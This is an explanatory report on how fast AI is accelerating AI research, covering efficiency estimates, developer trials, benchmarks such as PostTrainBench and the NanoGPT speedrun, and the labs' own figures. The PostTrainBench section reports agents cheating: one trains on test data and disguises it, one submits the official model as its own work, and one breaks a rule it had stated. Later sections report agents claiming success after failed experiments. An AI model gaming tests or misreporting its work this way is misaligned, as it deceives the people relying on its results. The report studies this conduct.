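| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, early 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
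| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some cover only pretraining, while those that include post-training can capture the large gains from models that reason before they answer. The estimates also cover different periods, and Ho and Whitfill think that progress may have sped up with the rise of these reasoning models.

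MIRI's estimate is high partly because it measures how quickly developers catch up with a level of capability that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but a company at the frontier has no better model to copy from. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

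Small samples also make the estimates unreliable. One common method is to find the model at each date that reaches a given level of capability with the least training compute, and fit a line to the results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain to a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Researchers discard such results, but less obvious errors of the same kind can remain. Statistical models reduce the noise by making stronger assumptions, such as the clearly false one that all companies have equally good software at any given time.

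A case without these problems suggests that severalfold gains per year are at least plausible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a twofold to fivefold gain per year from this and similar comparisons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025.

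Better data may account for much of what is called algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the term is a misleading name for everything that compute does not explain. He relies mainly on experience and admits that he offers little detailed evidence, but developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and artificially generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. A reliance on better data could weaken the feedback loop if good data has to come from people. It could also strengthen the loop, since AI can already filter data, write practice problems and check answers, and improvements in data may depend less on scale than improvements in network design do.

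The choice of rate can change the conclusions. Going from a threefold to a tenfold yearly gain roughly doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. Ho writes that this change would raise r "several-fold", which seems too high. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling r lowers the threshold from 15 percent per ECI point to about 7 percent. The estimated 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the more cautious 3 percent would not.

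Tadepalli tested this sensitivity more systematically. He pooled four estimates of efficiency progress, which gave about 2.5-fold a year, and compared this with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. He estimated r at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The second condition in his model is that AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough, which is probably true based on recent data.

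Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and an explosion followed in 49 percent of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, partly because the model omits experimental compute and the inputs are too uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs where progress was slowest and in 85 percent of the fifth where it was fastest.

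## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

The estimates of r are based mostly on data about research that people did. Controlled tests show more directly what AI can contribute. Some compare programmers working with and without AI, while others give an AI system a research task to do on its own.

### Trials with human programmers

In principle, a randomized trial is the cleanest way to measure uplift. Programmers list the tasks they plan to do, and researchers randomly choose the ones on which they may use AI, then compare how long the tasks take with and without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran such a trial from February to June 2025 and found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer).

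In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to its abstract, quoted in part in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers badly misjudged the effect. They expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

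This result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and programmers who know a project very well probably have the least to gain from help. It is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero change, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

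METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

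This hides a speed-up. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI cuts her total working time by 25 percent. But if she submits only the tasks she wouldn't mind doing by hand, and those are the ones where AI makes no difference, the trial shows no effect.

Some of this bias was probably present in the first trial too. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, excluded important or daunting tasks from the trial, as well as large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

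Working time has also become harder to measure. A programmer who sets an agent to work on one task often does something else while waiting, so it is unclear how many hours the first task took. People who use AI may write more tests or documentation, or choose different tasks, so the same number of hours can represent different amounts of work.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the overall speed-up in the follow-up experiment at about 6 percent, or about 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high estimate. The 20 percent figure is illustrative, and the true speed-up could be higher, because nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld.

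The obvious fixes have drawbacks. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would no longer be the programmers' real work. It could instead assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent people from holding back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need many more participants to detect the same effect.

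### Research tasks with a score

Tests of AI working alone avoid the problem of reluctant participants. RE-Bench, from 2024, became the model for these tests. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of chip code run faster, each with a numerical score. Human experts attempted the same tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours per task, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when given 32 hours.

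Whether agents or people did better depended on how much time they had. Agents made quick early gains and then stalled, while people kept finding improvements. Companies still use RE-Bench and similar tests in their system cards, the technical reports they publish alongside new models. METR (2026) points out that these reports usually reduce the result to a pass or fail against the score a person reaches in a set time, which discards most of the information. Many of the problems are also far from the research frontier, and an agent might do well on a textbook problem without being able to improve code that experts have already spent years optimizing.

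In July 2026, METR proposed an alternative called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Suppose people improve a program by 1 percent for every $2,500, while an agent finds a 1 percent improvement for its first $500 and nothing after that. The agent is the better choice for budgets between $500 and $2,500, and people are better above that, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

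### A second off a training run

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight H100 chips and train until the model's pretraining loss reaches 3.28. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human effort, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who recalled spending about 24 hours on each of six contributions that together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code. Using both sources, METR estimated that each 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, and cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

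Six AI models then worked alone for up to five days, spending up to $10,000 each, to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress, but training times vary from run to run, and their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time the most, by about 1.5 percent, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 percent.

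The table lists the main changes these two models made, with the verdicts of the person who maintains the contest.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Cut the planned training steps from 1,450 to 1,390 and gave the final stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shortened the stretch of text that some layers look back over in the final stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
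| Opus 4.8 | Trained past the end of the schedule until the loss touched the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Used a running average of the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stopped updating large parts of the network just short of the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Rewrote the code that feeds in training data | 0.4% | Good |

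These gains add up to more than the final totals because they come from the agents' own intermediate measurements, which noise inflates. The rejected changes are tuned too closely to this contest's target to be of much use elsewhere. Without them, about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's would remain.

The best change in the table is probably the last one, in which GPT-5.5 studied how long each training step took, found that loading the data was slowing training, and rewrote the loading code, much as a good human engineer would. But most of what the agents tried was less imaginative. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, largely by combining the same few settings in different ways, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

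At METR's estimated price, $10,000 worth of human labor would have bought an improvement of about 4 percent. METR uses apple picking to explain why running an agent ten times would not give ten times the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. An agent that can reach only the lower branches clears them quickly, leaving nothing for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach the higher branches.

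The comparison is rough, and in some ways biased against the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of their costs, because METR gave them 32 chips around the clock, which they used wastefully. The human cost excludes computing, although the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it for all of their records. METR expects a more efficient setup to make the agents' gains cheaper but not much larger. The starting record also already included some changes that AI had found, so some of the easy improvements had already been made.

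A bigger problem is that the price of human effort is very uncertain. If a 1 percent speed-up costs $1,000 in human labor instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The model's speed-up of 1 to 1.5 percent does not depend on this price, so it is the more reliable result. Contestants had put roughly $250,000 worth of labor into the speedrun by April 2026, far more than even the highest of these horizons.

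Gains of about this size have also appeared in full-size training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best ones. It sped up one important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's main model, by 23 percent. This cut the total training time by 1 percent, which implies that the calculation had taken up only about 5 percent of it. A 90-day training run would finish about a day early, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but hardly changes when the next model arrives.

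Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that AlphaEvolve can only work on a problem once an expert has defined a clear way to score the answers. Some research questions have such a score. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model provides the answers used to train a stronger one, and researchers can measure how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out. Wen and colleagues had an automated researcher work on this problem in April 2026. Chan and colleagues are apparently referring to that work when they write that AI systems, working autonomously, have beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem.

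### Turning a base model into an assistant

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger part of model building than optimizing a finished program does. It gives an agent a small base model, a target test, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent must find or write training data, choose a method, train the model and submit the result. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program).

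In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google, to write short Python functions. The base model scored zero. The agent found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Almost six hours later, training hit a time limit at 38 percent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter round of training, traced a crash in the evaluation to a missing file, and measured a score of 28.7 percent. A last round on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

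In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent over all the combinations. The base models averaged 7.5 percent before any post-training, and the versions post-trained by their makers averaged 51.1 percent. Much of the agents' gain came from correcting the format of answers. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples, without further training, raised their average to 18.1 percent.

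Agents beat the official models on some individual tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But Google built its version for general use, while the agent only had to improve the score on one test. The same agent also trained on the test questions in some of its other function-calling runs, because the public copy of the test is mislabeled "train". Rank and colleagues use an AI judge to catch cheating and give any flagged run the base model's score, so the 89 percent is reliable only if the judge didn't miss cheating in that run.

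The models cheated often enough to matter. Opus 4.6 had the highest average and also the most violations, flagged 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that the rules did not allow it to generate data with OpenAI's models, then used them to generate data about four and a half hours later.

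Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, scores 4.5 percent before post-training, and its official version scores 44.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5 percent, which closes about four-fifths of the gap, and Opus 4.8 reached 30.8 percent. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed a little over a third of the gap across all four base models. The March and November results are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably real.

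The software around a model also affects its score, so it is less clear how much of a result is due to the model itself. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 percent with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7 percent with an open-source alternative. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several projects that raised PostTrainBench results by giving agents a more structured workflow, for example by organizing their search for data or making them log each step. People designed much of that structure, so the AI's score in a test of fully automated research partly reflects human work.

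### Whole research projects

In all of these tests, someone other than the AI chose the problem and decided how to measure success. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, instead attempts everything from the idea to the finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues published an account of the system in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept, which seems right because workshops accept weaker papers than the main conferences do. People had also picked three promising ideas from about 40 that the system proposed, according to Trehan and Chopra, and reviewers accepted one of the three resulting papers.

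Trehan and Chopra ran a similar experiment and reported the failures in detail. They built a pipeline of six AI agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to propose ideas, form hypotheses, plan experiments and judge the results. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. The system drew on more than 135 published papers. Four ideas went forward after several rounds of review, which included advice from the researchers who wrote the original papers, and three of the four failed.

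One of the failures was an attempt to combine two existing methods so that an AI system could plan ahead inside its own learned model of an uncertain world. Training was slow, and the coding agent ran into its time limits with 1 percent of the steps complete. It mistook the delay for a bug and replaced the approach with a simpler, standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The plan was unworkable from the start. It needed more than the six hours on one chip that the system itself had recommended, and it called for only one run, which is too few to separate a real effect from luck.

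Another project was based on the assumption that a program called Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of recordings, but Dreamer has to learn by interacting with its environment. In the third project, on teamwork between AI agents, the system misread the paper it was building on and installed an outdated version of the software it needed. The agents also went ahead with a comparison in which the baseline method performed 95 percent below its published level, so beating it would have meant nothing. They regularly announced success after experiments that had plainly failed, and in drafts they called their work "the first ever paper" on its subject.

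The fourth project tested whether inconsistency in a model's answers can reveal a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules. The resulting paper explains why it mostly cannot. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors. Even in this project, a person had to notice that some of the model outputs under study were garbage.

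Four projects are far too few to say how often such failures happen, and the models date from mid-2025. Some of the problems, such as losing track of earlier decisions, have probably become less common since, but more recent tests suggest that others persist. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, although experienced researchers can solve them in hours or days. When a training run goes wrong, someone has to guess at causes and work out how to tell them apart. A model that fixes only the easy bugs saves time, but the project still has to wait for a person to fix the hard ones.

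### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The newest of these tests use ordinary work at Epoch AI, a research organization. In a February 2026 article for Epoch, Anson Ho described trying to hand three of the organization's tasks to AI agents, which failed all three. In a larger test in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders scored the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

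*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the study's standards on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. A person could easily make the same mistake in setting up the experiment, but Astra made a worse one by not checking the setup after it got a surprising result.

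*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a report published in November, again tested six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

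That last weakness could limit fully automated research more than the others. A system that produces one good idea in ten is very useful if it can recognize the good one, but otherwise a person has to read all ten.

The test also has limits. Epoch AI does not build large models, so its tasks resemble only part of the work at an AI company. It also judged the results against standards it wrote itself. The employee standard is demanding, since a draft that an editor can fix in an hour fails the test but may still have saved a day of work.

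### Where AI does well and where it does badly

Across these tests, AI does best on tasks where a computer can quickly score each attempt. It is weaker at choosing what to work on and judging whether a result is meaningful.

Fast scoring lets an agent make up for mediocre ideas by testing many of them. If only one in a hundred changes to a program helps, an agent that can test 650 will find several. This doesn't work when each test takes a month or when nobody can define success. Models also get more practice during post-training on tasks whose results can be checked.

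Trehan and Chopra suggest that gaps in the published record are another cause. Papers describe what worked and leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, so models learn from accounts in which research goes much more smoothly than it really does. This could help explain why their agents expected success and saw it where there was none. Trehan and Chopra also suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them too optimistic.

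The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Competition mathematics has exact answers, so attempts can be scored quickly, but the agents on PostTrainBench in March raised the average score in it only from 1.7 to 5 percent, while the official models scored 29.2 percent. Quick scoring didn't make up for a poor choice of method. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and few tried reinforcement learning, which has worked well for mathematics.

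Chan and colleagues, however, cite evidence that AI systems are in some situations better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Choosing between existing ideas may be easier than coming up with a good one or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Judgment probably consists of several skills, and AI seems to be acquiring them at different times.

Scores can also mislead. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 on NanoGPT were noise, and some of the best results on PostTrainBench came from cheating that the judge later caught. As agents get better at raising a score, the result depends more on whether the score measures the right thing, and so far humans have mostly made that judgment.

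### Why a test score is not a rate of progress

A model that scores 36 percent on PostTrainBench is better at post-training than one that scores 23 percent, but these figures don't measure how much sooner a company would finish its next model. Estimating that would require knowing how much human work the better agent replaces, what that work costs, and how much of the whole project it makes up. Of the tests described here, only the expenditure horizon measures the AI's contribution in money, and it does so for a single problem.

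Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in the work of a leading AI company, and existing tests cover only a few of them. Test designers prefer tasks that are short, cheap and easy to grade, which are the ones that suit AI best, so the tasks they leave out are more likely to be bottlenecks. Reports of AI making discoveries on its own have a similar bias, because people publish successes far more often than failures.

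The doubts about scale apply here too. NanoGPT has produced at least one idea that spread widely, a training method called Muon, but checking whether a new method works in a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

Some of these problems make AI look more useful than it is, but testing AI alone can also make it look less useful. People at AI companies give agents suitable jobs and correct their mistakes, and a good pairing of person and agent could achieve much more than either could alone. METR would like to measure this combination but considers the experiment hard to organize. The 2025 developer trial showed that the pairing can also do worse than a person alone.

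A model's usefulness also doesn't rise in proportion to its score. If a model meets 65 percent of a task's requirements, someone has to check and repair everything it produces, and rising to 80 percent may save little time if the remaining errors are hard to find. Once the output is reliably good enough, the person can stop doing the task. Epoch, for example, dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now leave part of that work to AI.

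## How much of their own research AI companies say AI does

Benchmarks measure how well an AI system does on problems that somebody else has set, but only the companies that build AI can see how much it contributes to their own research. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to publish figures in 2026. Anthropic released the first large set in June, in *When AI builds itself*. In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* and Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

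| Company | What it counts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of lines merged into production code that it can attribute to Claude | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
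| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding | 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents per workday of human labor, in eight-hour days | Below 1 until June 2026, 3.1 in mid-August |

The companies volunteered these numbers and chose what to count. Chan and colleagues call such reporting "incomplete and uneven". Outside accounts are scarce. Perrigo's TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) describes an October report on the companies' attempts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" at that work.

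### Claude's share of the code

Merging code means accepting a change into the company's shared code base. Anthropic considers its figure of 80 percent conservative because its records miss some of what Claude writes. The remaining lines also include code generated by ordinary software, so people wrote less than a fifth. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited a figure of 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

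Both percentages describe who wrote the lines of code, so a line counts the same whether an engineer specified the design in detail or Claude worked it out alone.

The eightfold rise is in the typical engineer's output, which was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic is slightly inconsistent about the baseline, which is 2024 in the body of its article and the whole of 2021–2025 in the summary. If output in 2025 was on average double the earlier level, an eightfold rise over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold rise over the five-year average. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

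By mid-2026, an engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote at least 6.4 times the 2024 amount. Even if Claude had taken over everything the engineer used to write, the rest of its code, more than five times the 2024 amount, would be code that nobody was producing before. So the value of Claude's contribution depends mostly on what this additional code is worth.

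Some of the work AI does is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had not been willing to assign an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

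Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that the 90 percent was supposed to cover only code that engineers commit to the relevant repositories. That is a fair reason to doubt that the extra code is junk, but much of it may still be unimportant, because reviewers mainly check whether a change works, and a working change may not matter much.

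Anthropic says the quality of the code has at least kept up. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

### A test of research judgment

Anthropic tried to measure how well Claude decides what to do next, which is closer to the core of research than writing code. It collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

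Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's next move 51 percent of the time. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached 64 percent. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these are not win rates against researchers in general. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

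At these rates, Claude would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time if one decision in ten were a wrong turn and the other nine were strong. That would make it a poor replacement for the researcher but possibly a good adviser, provided the researcher can tell which suggestions to take. Chan and colleagues correctly cite the test as evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than experts which steps are worth taking, though its advantage is mostly in cases where the expert is making a mistake.

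The second set of moments also checked the judge for bias. A Claude that simply preferred other Claudes' answers would have given them more than 20 percent. The check doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Any constant bias would affect both the 51 and 64 percent figures, so the improvement is more informative than either number.

Anthropic reports a steeper rise in how often Claude completes the work staff give it. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. Anthropic counted a session as a success if another instance of Claude read it and judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of problems may have changed over those months as people learned what to ask for.

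The most ambitious case is a project on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for skilled programmers, the researchers' week would have cost about $12,000, so the agents did far better at a similar cost. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

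### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's September figure of 26 percent comes closest to showing who does the research. Chan and colleagues define it as the proportion of research and development work that AI completed autonomously "with only high-level human supervision". The figure made headlines, including Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

A rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is very fast, and it covers more than coding, but it doesn't mean that AI replaced a quarter of the researchers or contributed a quarter of the progress. Suppose people closely direct all 100 units of a company's work one month. The next month they direct the same 100 units, and AI completes another 35 on its own. AI's share is now 35 out of 135, or 26 percent, although nobody has handed over any of their old work. If each additional unit is worth a tenth as much as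 one of the others, the total value of the work has risen by 3.5 percent.

The amount of supervision is also partly a choice. Staff may check an agent less because it makes fewer mistakes or because they are busy supervising many others, and either would raise the figure. Anthropic published the figure with a measure of how well people oversee the agents' actions, and the two are best read together. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor numbers like these.

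### Agents at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's data mostly cover how much its researchers use agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For the top tenth, the figure was more than $7,000.

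The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday amounts to roughly one agent running around the clock for each person working that day. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them come to about 25 hours. The ratio does not show that the workforce has quadrupled, because it counts an hour of running time as equal to an hour of human labor. An agent may do a day's work in that hour, or spend it on an approach that a person would have dropped after five minutes.

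The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to internal coding is even harder to interpret, because it is given without a starting share. That share must have been 1 percent or less. It could have gone from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, which would hardly affect the rest of the company's research, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, which would take much of the hardware away from experiments. In both cases the figure measures how much compute OpenAI uses for AI labor and doesn't show how much that labor produces.

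OpenAI also reports data that are closer to research results. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but a person still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's statement that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

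OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research activities drawn up by Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. This is only weak evidence that people still do the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while a program takes thousands of tokens.

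The most convincing evidence may be that researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Unlike counts of lines or tokens, these measures can't improve just because output has become easier to produce. They suggest that agents have removed the delay of waiting for a colleague who knows how to fix the problem.

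Google has disclosed much less. Chan and colleagues quote statements that Google and OpenAI made for a METR report in May 2026. Google said that AI plays some part in nearly all of its coding and technical design and in coming up with research ideas, though the extent varies by task. OpenAI said much the same about practically all parts of the company. These statements support the claim that AI helps to build AI, but they include no numbers for estimating how much.

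### From more code to more progress

An example shows how AI can do most of the coding without doubling the speed of research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four for coding, three for waiting on experiments, and three for deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. AI then takes over 80 percent of the coding and does it instantly. The remaining coding takes 0.8 weeks, so the new speed is

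10 ÷ (0.8 + 3 + 3) ≈ 1.5 times the old one

If someone has to spend a week reviewing the AI's code, the speedup falls to about 1.3 times. Even if AI did all the coding and nobody reviewed it, the project would run only 1.7 times as fast. AI that does 80 percent of the coding would double the project's speed only if coding took up at least 62.5 percent of the project's time to begin with.

The example also assumes that 80 percent of the lines take 80 percent of the coding time. If the last fifth is harder and takes half of the coding time, the project still takes eight weeks, a speedup of only 1.25 times.

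Researchers can avoid some of this by working on several projects at once. If the researcher fills the three weeks of waiting with other projects, her output depends on her own time per project, which falls from seven weeks to 3.8. She can then finish about 1.8 times as many projects, as long as there is enough compute for all their experiments.

Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed code change, and Anthropic calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity.

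Anthropic nevertheless thinks the parts of research that AI does well account for most progress. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that progress between them consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only choose research directions, each of them can guide much more work. This is a plausible description of how AI research is done, but it supports a large speed-up only if labs can also run many more experiments.

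Two studies of programmers outside the AI companies examined what happened to the additional code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the view that AI only adds broken code. However, developers who know that their employer wants twice the output can split their work into smaller changes or choose easier ones, and a firm would not reverse a change merely because it was unimportant.

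Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a 2026 article by MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise in proportion to releases.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The study by He and colleagues measured an early stage, where AI helps most, while Demirer and colleagues also measured later stages, where the finished product needs testing, decisions and customers. An AI company's equivalent of a release is an improvement that researchers adopt in training a major model, and none of the figures in the table counts those. An AI company might still turn code into results more efficiently than a typical software firm because it doesn't need to find users for a training improvement, though it does need compute to test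 each one.

### How much faster staff think they work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower" but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

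METR (2026) ran a larger and more careful survey of 349 programmers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. The median participant reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

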